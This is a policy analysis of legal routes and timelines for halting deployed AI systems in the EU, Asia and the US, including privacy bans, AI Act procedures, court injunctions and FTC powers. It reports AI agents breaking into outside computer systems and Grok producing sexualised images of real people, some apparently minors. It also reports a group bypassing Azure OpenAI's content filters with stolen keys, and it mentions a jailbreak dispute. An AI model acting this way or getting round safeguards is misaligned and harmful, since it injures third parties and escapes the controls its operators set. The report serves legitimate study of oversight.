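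Christakis and Raj contrast South Korea's cooperative result with the stalemate in Italy, and they attribute DeepSeek's better behaviour in South Korea partly to the commission's reputation for tough enforcement. That is a fair explanation of why the company changed its practices. But the Korean approach is less encouraging as a way to stop a dangerous system, because it took longer than the Italian one and left the service running.

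### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

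This is the best available estimate of the scale before any government blocked the service, but the group extrapolated it from a random sample of 20,000 images and did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. The total therefore includes pictures of invented people and cannot be used to determine how many real people Grok depicted without their consent.

Malaysia's communications regulator was the first of the two to act. TechNode Global (2026) reports that it sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, citing a section of Malaysian communications law that forbids obscene and grossly offensive content and demanding effective safeguards. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator considered this insufficient and restricted access to Grok on 11 January.

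Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access to Grok on 10 January 2026 under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The ministry initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornography from real photographs of Indonesians, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

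By then Grok had made nearly all of the estimated 3 million images. At the average rate, it made more than a million of them between Malaysia's first notice and 8 January, but an immediate Malaysian block would have prevented few of these. A national block only restricts use inside the country, where people can usually get around it with a VPN. An Indonesian block, for example, doesn't stop someone in London from uploading a photograph of a woman in Jakarta.

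The company's own measures applied more widely than the government blocks. Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reports that xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 8 January, two days before the first block. The restriction covered non-paying users everywhere, but it was only a partial fix because subscribers could still make the images. xAI adopted it while regulators from Europe to Asia were condemning the service. The blocks may have mattered most as pressure on the company to go further.

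Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days, once it had confirmed that X had added safeguards, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after 22 days, based on a written commitment from X. Indonesian National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026) describes the return as conditional and under constant evaluation.

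### Why privacy law was the fast route in Europe

The GDPR is well suited to halting AI services quickly. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU, and nearly every chatbot handles personal data. Regulators can ban data processing without first issuing a warning or fine. They may need no more evidence than a privacy policy and an exchange of letters, as the DeepSeek order showed.

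Italy also had the advantage that neither company had an office in the EU at the time. Under the EU's one-stop shop arrangement, when a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's authority normally leads on cross-border cases, and the others have to work through it. OpenAI had no lead authority in March 2023, so the Garante could act by itself.

Repeating the ChatGPT ban would be harder now. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's data protection authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and became its lead authority under the GDPR. To impose a similar ban, another EU country's authority would generally have to use the urgency procedure in Article 66, which lets it bypass the lead authority in exceptional circumstances and adopt provisional measures immediately. These measures apply only on its own territory and for no more than three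 months. For a lasting measure, it can request an urgent decision from the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The board must adopt that decision within two weeks.

Article 66's three-month limit would not have mattered in the Garante's 2023 case against OpenAI, because OpenAI returned after 29 days. It would matter a great deal against a company that waited for the order to expire. The DeepSeek ban would have lapsed at the end of April 2025 if the Garante could have used only Article 66.

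On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT. The judge held that, under the one-stop shop, the case should have gone to Ireland once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognised, even though the Garante had lawfully opened it beforehand. She mentioned Article 66 as an exception but found that it did not apply. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

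*Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that it creates a gap. Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and early 2023, so it may have no power to punish that conduct, and after the ruling no other authority does either. DeepSeek could use the same reasoning by opening an EU office shortly before an authority fined it. The argument is persuasive about fines, but less clearly applies to a ban already in place. The court treated jurisdiction as fixed at the time of the final decision, which favours an authority that decides quickly.

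The ban changed the product within a month, while the fine came 19 months after the ban and was later overturned. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) makes the similar point that no final European penalty over ChatGPT's launch has survived, but regulators' interventions have repeatedly changed what companies do. In August 2024, for example, the Irish authority urgently asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on the public posts of EU users. X agreed to stop the training permanently, and the case ended in September with the chatbot still running.

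However, a regulator can use privacy law to stop an AI service only if it finds a fault in how the company handles personal data, and the danger may lie elsewhere. For example, a company could handle personal data lawfully and still offer a model that gives anyone usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

### The AI Act's route for AI systems

The EU's AI Act has procedures that deal with dangers of that kind more directly. Article 79 covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Each country's market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with the law, handles these cases.

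The authority first needs sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk. It must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, and there is no time limit for this. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority sets. That period can be at most 15 working days and may be shorter under other EU product law.

The authority imposes provisional measures only if the company fails to act adequately in that time. It can then prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it, and it must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright, such as AI that manipulates people into seriously harming themselves. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified. If somebody does,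 the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether it is justified, or 60 days for a banned practice. The national measure can stay in force during this time, so an objection is more likely to shorten a halt than to delay its start.

EU product law also gives the company at least ten working days to be heard before the authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent. With two to four weeks for a technical evaluation, two for the hearing and three for correction, an ordinary case would take seven to nine weeks. An authority that already had strong evidence could skip the hearing as urgent and set a correction deadline of a day or two. It might then finish in one to two weeks, mostly spent on the evaluation. Even this optimistic minimum is several times longer than the Garante needed for DeepSeek.

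The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise many chatbots. Article 75 gives it the supervisory powers when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### The AI Act's route for general-purpose models

Article 93 applies to the underlying model. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

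The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article does not set that condition for a request for restriction or withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate, and the structured dialogue beforehand is optional. Providers have the same right to a hearing period of at least ten working days, with the same exception for urgency. If the Commission already had convincing evidence, it could in theory make a request within days. Three to six weeks is more realistic, because the Commission would probably want to run its own tests, hold a hearing and write a decision that could survive a challenge in the EU courts. A provider willing to risk the fine could keep its model online even longer.

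The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that change how parts of the Act apply, particularly to industrial AI and to products that already have their own safety laws. The debate over delay centred on the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission had proposed postponing these duties to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

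Postponing those duties weakens Article 79 even if the article is in force, because an authority cannot find a system in breach of a requirement that does not yet apply. Article 93 has a similar gap, since providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their duties. Both powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so these estimates are based on the legal text, not completed cases.

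## How fast can a court order an AI system stopped?

Anyone with a valid legal claim can ask a US judge for an emergency order, without waiting for a regulator or a new AI law. Judges have sometimes granted such orders on the day of the request. But no US court appears to have shut down a widely used AI model this way. The closest examples are orders that closed one user's account or stopped a company from using a product name.

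### From complaint to appeal

A federal case begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts and the legal claims but doesn't itself stop the AI system. A plaintiff who wants the system stopped quickly files a motion for a temporary restraining order (TRO) with the complaint, along with sworn statements and a draft order for the judge to sign. If the provider has notice, its lawyers usually respond within days, and the judge may hold a short hearing.

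Rule 65 allows an ex parte order, issued without hearing the other side, only if the harm would come before that side could respond. This condition is rarely met when the defendant provides a hosted model, because such a company has a known address and a legal department and can't hide its service by moving it overnight. Phoning the company's lawyers takes only minutes, which weakens any argument that the harm is too urgent to give notice.

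When a judge issues a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice, its 14-day limit starts, and the rule requires the court to hear the preliminary injunction motion as soon as possible, ahead of almost all its other business.

Rule 65 also requires the applicant to provide security, a sum that would compensate the other side if the order proved wrongful. If a provider earned $10 million a day from a model, a 14-day stop would cost it $140 million in revenue, and few private plaintiffs could guarantee that much. But judges have wide discretion over the amount and sometimes ask public-interest groups for little or nothing. The federal government does not have to provide security.

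The preliminary injunction stage takes longer because both sides submit more evidence. In the federal district that includes San Francisco, the local rules normally require at least 35 days between a motion and its hearing, though a judge can shorten this. In 2026, Apple accused OpenAI of using its trade secrets and told the court that the harm grew with "every day that passes without an injunction", 9to5Mac reported. Apple filed its motion by early August, and the hearing was set for 1 October.

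Apple also asked the court to expedite discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. Someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous would probably need faster discovery too, because the provider holds the internal test results and usage logs.

The losing side usually cannot appeal a temporary restraining order (TRO). An appeal against a preliminary injunction takes months, so a provider would also ask for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal, normally from the trial judge first and then from the appeals court. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the court considers whether the provider is likely to win its appeal, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. An appeals court can also pause an order for a few days while it reads the filings, so a model could be back online before any judge had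 reviewed the evidence again.

### Would a dangerous model meet the *Winter* test?

The US Supreme Court set out the current test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and judges apply much the same test to temporary restraining orders (TROs). The Court held that an applicant must meet all four parts of the test: it is likely to win the case, it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships favours it, and the order is in the public interest.

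The Supreme Court said the lower court had been too lenient in accepting a possibility of irreparable harm. The Navy said it had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The Court ruled for the Navy mainly because it thought realistic training mattered more to the public than the harm the groups feared.

The test is much easier to meet for some AI harms than for others. In the earlier hypothetical, a hospital model recommends too much blood thinner. Records would show that the doses rose after the update, and a pharmacist could testify to the correct dose. The patients would have a good chance of meeting the first part of the test, which is to show that they are likely to win.

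If a plaintiff claims that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts may disagree about how much the model adds to what a textbook provides, and the model's answers may depend on how the tester words the questions. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak. A judge asked for a temporary restraining order would have had to choose between those conclusions within days.

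The second part, irreparable harm, is even harder for this plaintiff to show. Death is irreparable, but the plaintiff must show that it is likely to occur before the case ends. If credible experts put the chance of a mass-casualty attack in that time at 1 in 100, a safety regulator might find the risk intolerable. A judge applying *Winter* literally would still find that the attack isn't likely. The plaintiff could reply that a risk of thousands of deaths deserves more weight than the same risk of a small loss, but that argument is difficult because the Court held in *Winter* that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough.

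In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that an applicant who raises serious questions about the merits, but hasn't shown that it is likely to win, can still get a preliminary injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. The applicant must still show that irreparable harm is likely. Judges also tend to doubt that a matter is urgent if the applicant knew of the danger for months before asking for an order.

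To assess the balance of hardships, a judge would compare the danger with the provider's losses. The judge would also weigh the public interest, which includes the customers who would lose the service, some of which may be hospitals or government agencies. A narrow request helps on both factors. Disabling only the dosing function would cost the provider little and leave the hospitals with the rest of the model. If the request were to shut down the whole model, the provider could call many sympathetic witnesses from among its customers.

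### Who can sue, and under what law?

A plaintiff must have standing before a federal court will apply the *Winter* test, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. Under *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a future injury must generally be "certainly impending", although the Supreme Court has accepted a substantial risk of injury in some cases.

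A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to stop the use of AI in the state. On 9 October 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Within a week, OpenAI argued that potential future harms were not an injury and that barring the company from Hawaii would not remedy them, as Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports. The second argument has some force, since other companies' models would still be available there.

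Someone a model has already hurt can more easily show an injury, but may still be unable to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man police had choked could sue for damages but could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again. A chatbot user who has deleted the app would face the same objection. Current users, and people being targeted by someone with a model's help, are in a stronger position.

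A plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles them to sue over this kind of wrong. No federal statute gives private citizens a general right to have a dangerous AI model withdrawn, so plaintiffs rely on older law, such as negligence, product liability and consumer protection. Companies raise free-speech defences, among others.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The ruling helped later plaintiffs, but it came seven months after she sued and only allowed the lawsuit to continue.

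### How much of a service can one plaintiff stop?

Even a plaintiff who wins may get an order that covers only a small part of the service. In February 2025, judges in three districts blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide, including for people who had not sued. On 27 June, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given federal courts. A judge may go no further than is needed to give each plaintiff complete relief.

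The decision concerned orders against the government, but its reasoning about the powers of federal courts would presumably apply to private companies too. How broad an order can be depends on the type of danger. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. A judge can protect the person who sued only by having the music turned down, which also helps everyone else on the street. A model that attacks computers across the internet at random is similar, because an order limited to one plaintiff's computers wouldn't reliably protect them. If the danger comes from a particular user, the judge can protect the plaintiff by having that user's account closed.

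*Doe v. OpenAI*, a California state case, shows how quickly a court can issue a narrow order of that kind. A woman using the name Jane Doe said that her former boyfriend had become delusional while using ChatGPT and had used it to produce fake psychological reports about her and an encoded death threat. A criminal court ordered his release on 8 April 2026. She sued the next day, and her law firm, Edelson PC, set out her account in its *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

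At a hearing on 13 April, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order came four days after the lawsuit was filed. The application was ex parte only in the looser Californian sense of a request on very short notice, since OpenAI's lawyers received notice on 9 April.

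The company had also offered to suspend the account that same day, so the judge mainly made an existing suspension binding. Doe wanted more, including the man's chat logs and warnings to other possible victims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) objected that the man was not a party and could not defend his own interests.

The four days also leave out most of the period of danger. According to Doe, OpenAI had warning signs long before any court did. She says its systems flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it in August 2025, and that the company upheld that decision on appeal, then reversed it a day later. She reported the user to OpenAI as her stalker on 13 November, 151 days before the judge's order.

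*CASA* leaves plaintiffs some routes to a broader order. The Court did not rule out class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and 13 days after the decision a federal judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order again. *CASA* also does not bind state courts, because it interprets a federal statute about federal courts. Plaintiffs who want to stop a whole company may prefer state court partly for that reason.

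### Two attempts to stop the leading companies

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The state alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida was enforcing its own consumer-protection law, so it did not need to prove the kind of personal injury that a private plaintiff must show in federal court.

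OpenAI then moved the case to federal court, a step called removal. It argued that the lawsuit raised questions of federal law because the complaint mentioned the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports. On 10 July Florida asked the judge to send the case back to state court (remand), saying it was relying only on state law and had cited the federal act as an example of unfair conduct. The state called the company's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

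The federal judge agreed with Florida that her court lacked jurisdiction. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported the remand on 10 September, 101 days after Florida sued. A state court cannot proceed with a case while it is in federal court. Florida could have asked the federal judge for an emergency order, but that would have been hard to reconcile with its claim that she lacked jurisdiction.

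On 28 September, 119 days after suing OpenAI, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, the state's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. Removal to federal court explains much of the delay, but the state could have filed the motion with its complaint in June. OpenAI can now argue that the matter was never urgent.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the order the state wants, which would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and forbid the company to misrepresent how safe the chatbot is. It would also restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. Adults could keep using the existing service, so only the ban on minors would halt a deployed system, and only for some of its users.

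To support its motion, Florida cites recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The state's attorney general says OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion also uses OpenAI's public support for regulation against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

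Those statements may help Florida argue that an order would serve the public interest, but they do not prove that OpenAI broke the state's consumer law. The hacking incidents are better evidence of danger than of deceptive marketing to Floridians. The ban on misrepresentation and the limits on minors fit the lawsuit more closely than the ban on developing new models. A judge would also have to define "independent safety guardrails" precisely enough for OpenAI to know what it had to do.

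No ruling on the motion had been reported by 5 December 2026, 68 days after Florida filed it. The September remand is the latest reported ruling in the case.

The second lawsuit is broader. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The groups want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Models already in use would apparently stay online.

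The groups rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies put people's health at risk and disrupt the use of computers and other property. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That claim of injury would be weak in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing by choosing to spend money opposing something.

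California's rules are more favourable to plaintiffs. Its unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. The state's test for interim orders is also more flexible than the *Winter* test. According to Doe's lawyers, a stronger showing of harm can make up for a weaker case on the merits, and vice versa.

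The groups may therefore still have standing, but they would have to show that each company's future models are unlawful before anyone has seen those models. Five days after the filing, Dino (2026) mentioned no ruling in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, and none had been reported by 5 December. Neither Dino nor ABC News mentions a request for a temporary restraining order.

### Why Microsoft gets its orders so quickly

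Microsoft has repeatedly obtained ex parte orders against criminal networks within days. On 22 February 2010 it filed a sealed complaint in federal court in Virginia against the unknown operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The same day, a judge ordered VeriSign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, to cut off 277 domain names the network used.

Microsoft returned to the same court in December 2024 over a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had used customers' stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying users, to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Its software let people generate images that the service's filters were meant to block. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, and the company announced the seizure on 10 January 2025.

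The ex parte rule exists for defendants like these, who could have moved to new servers within hours if Microsoft had warned them. Microsoft could also cite statutes that plainly covered their conduct, such as the federal law against computer hacking. Criminals have no legitimate business for a judge to weigh against the harm, and they seldom come to court to object. The orders did not require the defendants' cooperation, because an established company controlled the domain names.

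A plaintiff suing an AI provider has almost none of these advantages. The provider appears in court, disputes the evidence and has millions of lawful customers. The order in the Storm-2139 case closed the criminals' route to the model but left it running for everyone else.

Microsoft's speed in court also depended on long preparation. It sued about five months after discovering the stolen keys in July 2024. Because Microsoft owned the service, it could collect evidence from its own logs and cancel stolen keys without a judge's permission, which an outsider who suspects that a model is dangerous cannot do.

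### How long an order is likely to take

Trademark disputes give a better idea of how long a court takes when an AI company contests an order. On 9 June 2025, IYO, a small technology company, sued over OpenAI's use of the name "io" for planned devices, and it won a temporary restraining order 11 days later. In March 2026 the judge still had not decided on a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning 'Io' Name* (2026). The longer injunction was in place by 14 May 2026, when Moreno's *OpenAI Seeks To Overturn Injunction In 'IO' TM Fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted it overturned.

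Cameo, which sells personalised celebrity videos, sued OpenAI in late October 2025 over a feature of the same name in its video app, Sora. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Cameo obtained a temporary restraining order in late November and a preliminary injunction on 14 February 2026, about 15 weeks after it sued. A dispute about whether a model is safe would probably take at least as long, because this case involved familiar law and the remedy required OpenAI to do little more than rename the feature.

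The estimates below run from the lawsuit to the order and assume that the judge grants it.

| Order | Low | Typical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRO | Same day to 2 days | 4 to 14 days | About 4 weeks |
| Preliminary injunction | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 4 months | 9 to 12 months |

The low figures come from Waledac and the birthright citizenship litigation. A court would act that quickly only if nobody could safely warn the defendant or if the dispute was mostly about law. *Doe* and the IYO case support the typical range for a TRO, and Cameo's suit supports the high figure. For preliminary injunctions, the typical range is based mainly on Cameo's suit and the high figure mainly on the IYO case.

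About a week seems realistic for a temporary restraining order disabling the dosing function in a case like the hospital patients'. A plaintiff who sought to shut down an entire frontier model to prevent a catastrophe would be more likely to lose than to win after a delay. If a case is filed in state court, removal to federal court can also add months before a judge considers the evidence, as it did in Florida.

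## What can the FTC and the FCC order, and how long do they take?

A government agency does not have to show that it was personally injured, as private plaintiffs must, but it can act only under the statutes Congress gave it. Two US agencies have already acted over AI products: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television networks. Judges have sometimes stopped a fraudulent business on the day the FTC sued it. Either agency would find it much harder to stop an honest company with a dangerous model.

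### The FTC's two routes

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as one involving a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An unfairness claim fits a dangerous model better, because the provider may have said nothing false. But the FTC would then have to show that the likely injury outweighs the benefits of a service that millions of people use.

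The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative law judge. The commissioners can issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, but at trial the agency's lawyers must show that a violation is more likely than not. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who make the final decision. Their cease-and-desist order generally becomes binding 60 days after the company receives it, unless the Commission or a court grants a stay.

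The FTC can take a long time to issue its own order when the company fights the complaint. In March 2022 the FTC issued a complaint against Intuit over advertisements that called its TurboTax software free. The commissioners issued their order on 22 January 2024, almost 22 months later. According to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), the appeals court refused to suspend the order in March 2024 but ruled against the agency two years later. Judge Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that only a court, not an agency's own judge, may decide deceptive-advertising claims.

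That ruling binds only the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But a company may challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so an AI provider with customers in Texas could file there. The judges did not decide whether the FTC may still try unfairness claims itself.

Section 13(b) of the Act lets the FTC ask a federal judge directly for a TRO, a preliminary injunction or, in "proper cases", a permanent injunction. The FTC needs reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. The judge then weighs the equities, considers how likely the agency is to win, and decides whether an order would serve the public interest. Courts have generally not required the FTC to prove irreparable harm, which private applicants must do under *Winter*. That removes a serious obstacle to preventing a catastrophe that is possible but unlikely, though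 the FTC would still have to show that it was likely to win.

Even this easier test does not guarantee an order. The FTC sued Intuit for a preliminary injunction on 28 March 2022, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026) recounts, and the judge denied the request within four weeks. By then the tax season was over and Intuit had withdrawn some of the advertisements.

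### What the FTC lost in *AMG Capital*

For decades the FTC also used section 13(b) to recover consumers' money, a practice that Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) describes as routine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section allows injunctions but not orders to repay money.

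The decision left the FTC's power to halt a practice intact. In November 2022, for example, an appeals court upheld the injunctions in a large real-estate fraud case but cancelled the money award because of *AMG*. The FTC lost some bargaining power, since a company facing only an injunction has less reason to settle quickly. To recover money for consumers, the agency must now either finish an administrative case first or prove that the company broke a more specific rule or statute, such as the Telemarketing Sales Rule.

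### Long investigations, short court cases

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The system falsely flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The FTC alleged that in one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person's image in over 130 stores.

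On 19 December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years (FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023)). Rite Aid had first used the technology more than 11 years earlier and last used it 41 months earlier. In a statement quoted by Chain Store Age, the company said it had stopped before the FTC began investigating. If so, the system ran for nearly eight years without an FTC investigation, and it was already out of use when the order came.

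Once the FTC is ready to sue, a court order can come much faster. Air AI sold software that it said could hold sales conversations in place of human staff. The FTC sued on 25 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies*, and the company agreed to a preliminary injunction that a judge entered 17 days later. A final order followed on 31 March 2026. In June 2024, a judge froze FBA Machine's assets and put a receiver in charge on the same day the FTC sued. The company had promised customers income from online shops run with AI software. Both cases concerned how the companies sold their products, not whether an AI model was safe.

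Such speed is common in the FTC's fraud cases. Its litigation report lists eight consumer cases, filed between February 2025 and June 2026, in which a judge granted a TRO. The orders came zero to eight days after the complaint, half of them within a day. Many were ex parte because a fraudster who hears of a lawsuit can move the money, which is rarely a worry with a large AI provider.

The report also shows that a preliminary injunction can take months when the defendant has the means to resist. The FTC sued International Markets Live, which sold courses in financial trading, on 1 May 2025 and waited 102 days for a contested preliminary injunction. When it sued to stop the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences from buying a competitor, it got a TRO the next day, but the preliminary injunction took 156 days and a hearing of about a week. A dispute over a frontier model would probably look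 more like the Edwards case, with expert witnesses on both sides. But a TRO against a deployed model would cut off its customers at once, whereas the Edwards TRO only put a merger on hold.

### Orders to delete a model

If a company trained a model on data it obtained or kept unlawfully, the FTC may require it to delete both the data and the model, because a company that deleted only the data would still benefit from the violation through the model.

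In January 2021, the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement became final in May, almost four months later, and gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Rite Aid's settlement also requires the company to delete algorithms derived from customers' images.

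Deleting a frontier model would be more drastic than temporarily halting it. A developer cannot reliably remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, so it might have to train a replacement from scratch, which takes months.

The companies in these cases mostly accepted deletion as part of a settlement, so judges have rarely had to decide whether the FTC can impose it on a company that refuses. Such a company might cite *AMG* and argue that deletion amounts to making it give up unlawful gains, which section 13(b) does not allow. The agency could answer that deletion prevents further use of unlawfully obtained data, as an ordinary injunction might. That answer seems stronger while the model is in use than after the company has retired it. This theory also requires a fault in the data, so the agency could not use it to make a company delete a dangerous model trained on lawful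 data.

### Would the FTC act against a dangerous model?

The FTC's recent decisions suggest that it would hesitate to act against a model merely because people could misuse it. In 2024 the agency barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews because users could produce fake ones. It set that order aside on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The FTC found no allegation that Rytr itself had deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would break the law (DiResta, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, 2026). The agency also relied on President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to seek changes to past orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

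The FTC still pursues companies that make false claims about AI. Workado, for instance, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and allegedly overstated its accuracy. The final order forbids misleading claims but lets the company keep selling the detector. In the earlier hypothetical about blood thinners, if the provider advertised the dosing advice as reliable, the FTC could probably argue that it had deceived hospitals. An order like Workado's would make the provider correct its advertising, but the model could keep recommending the wrong dose.

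The break-ins by AI agents that Florida cites against OpenAI have made the FTC more willing to investigate. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, compared agents to tools and rejected the idea that a company can blame the tool for what it does. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It may be consistent with the Rytr decision, because a model that attacks another company's computers has caused an injury itself, while Rytr's tool only gave users an opportunity to cause one.

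Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had issued subpoenas by 15 October. Such a subpoena compels a company to provide information but doesn't restrict its models. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the subpoena, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it. These steps can add months before the agency files a complaint.

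### What the FCC can reach

The Communications Act gives the FCC authority over interstate communication by wire and radio, and over the carriers and broadcasters that provide it. If an AI system makes phone calls, for example, the agency can act against the caller or the phone company. It has no comparable authority over a chatbot that people use through a website.

The FCC probably could not order internet providers to block the website either. In January 2025, a federal appeals court held that broadband is an "information service", which means the FCC cannot regulate broadband companies as it regulates phone companies. The FCC's authority over users' devices is also limited. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court held that the agency's general authority did not extend to what a device does with a television broadcast after receiving it.

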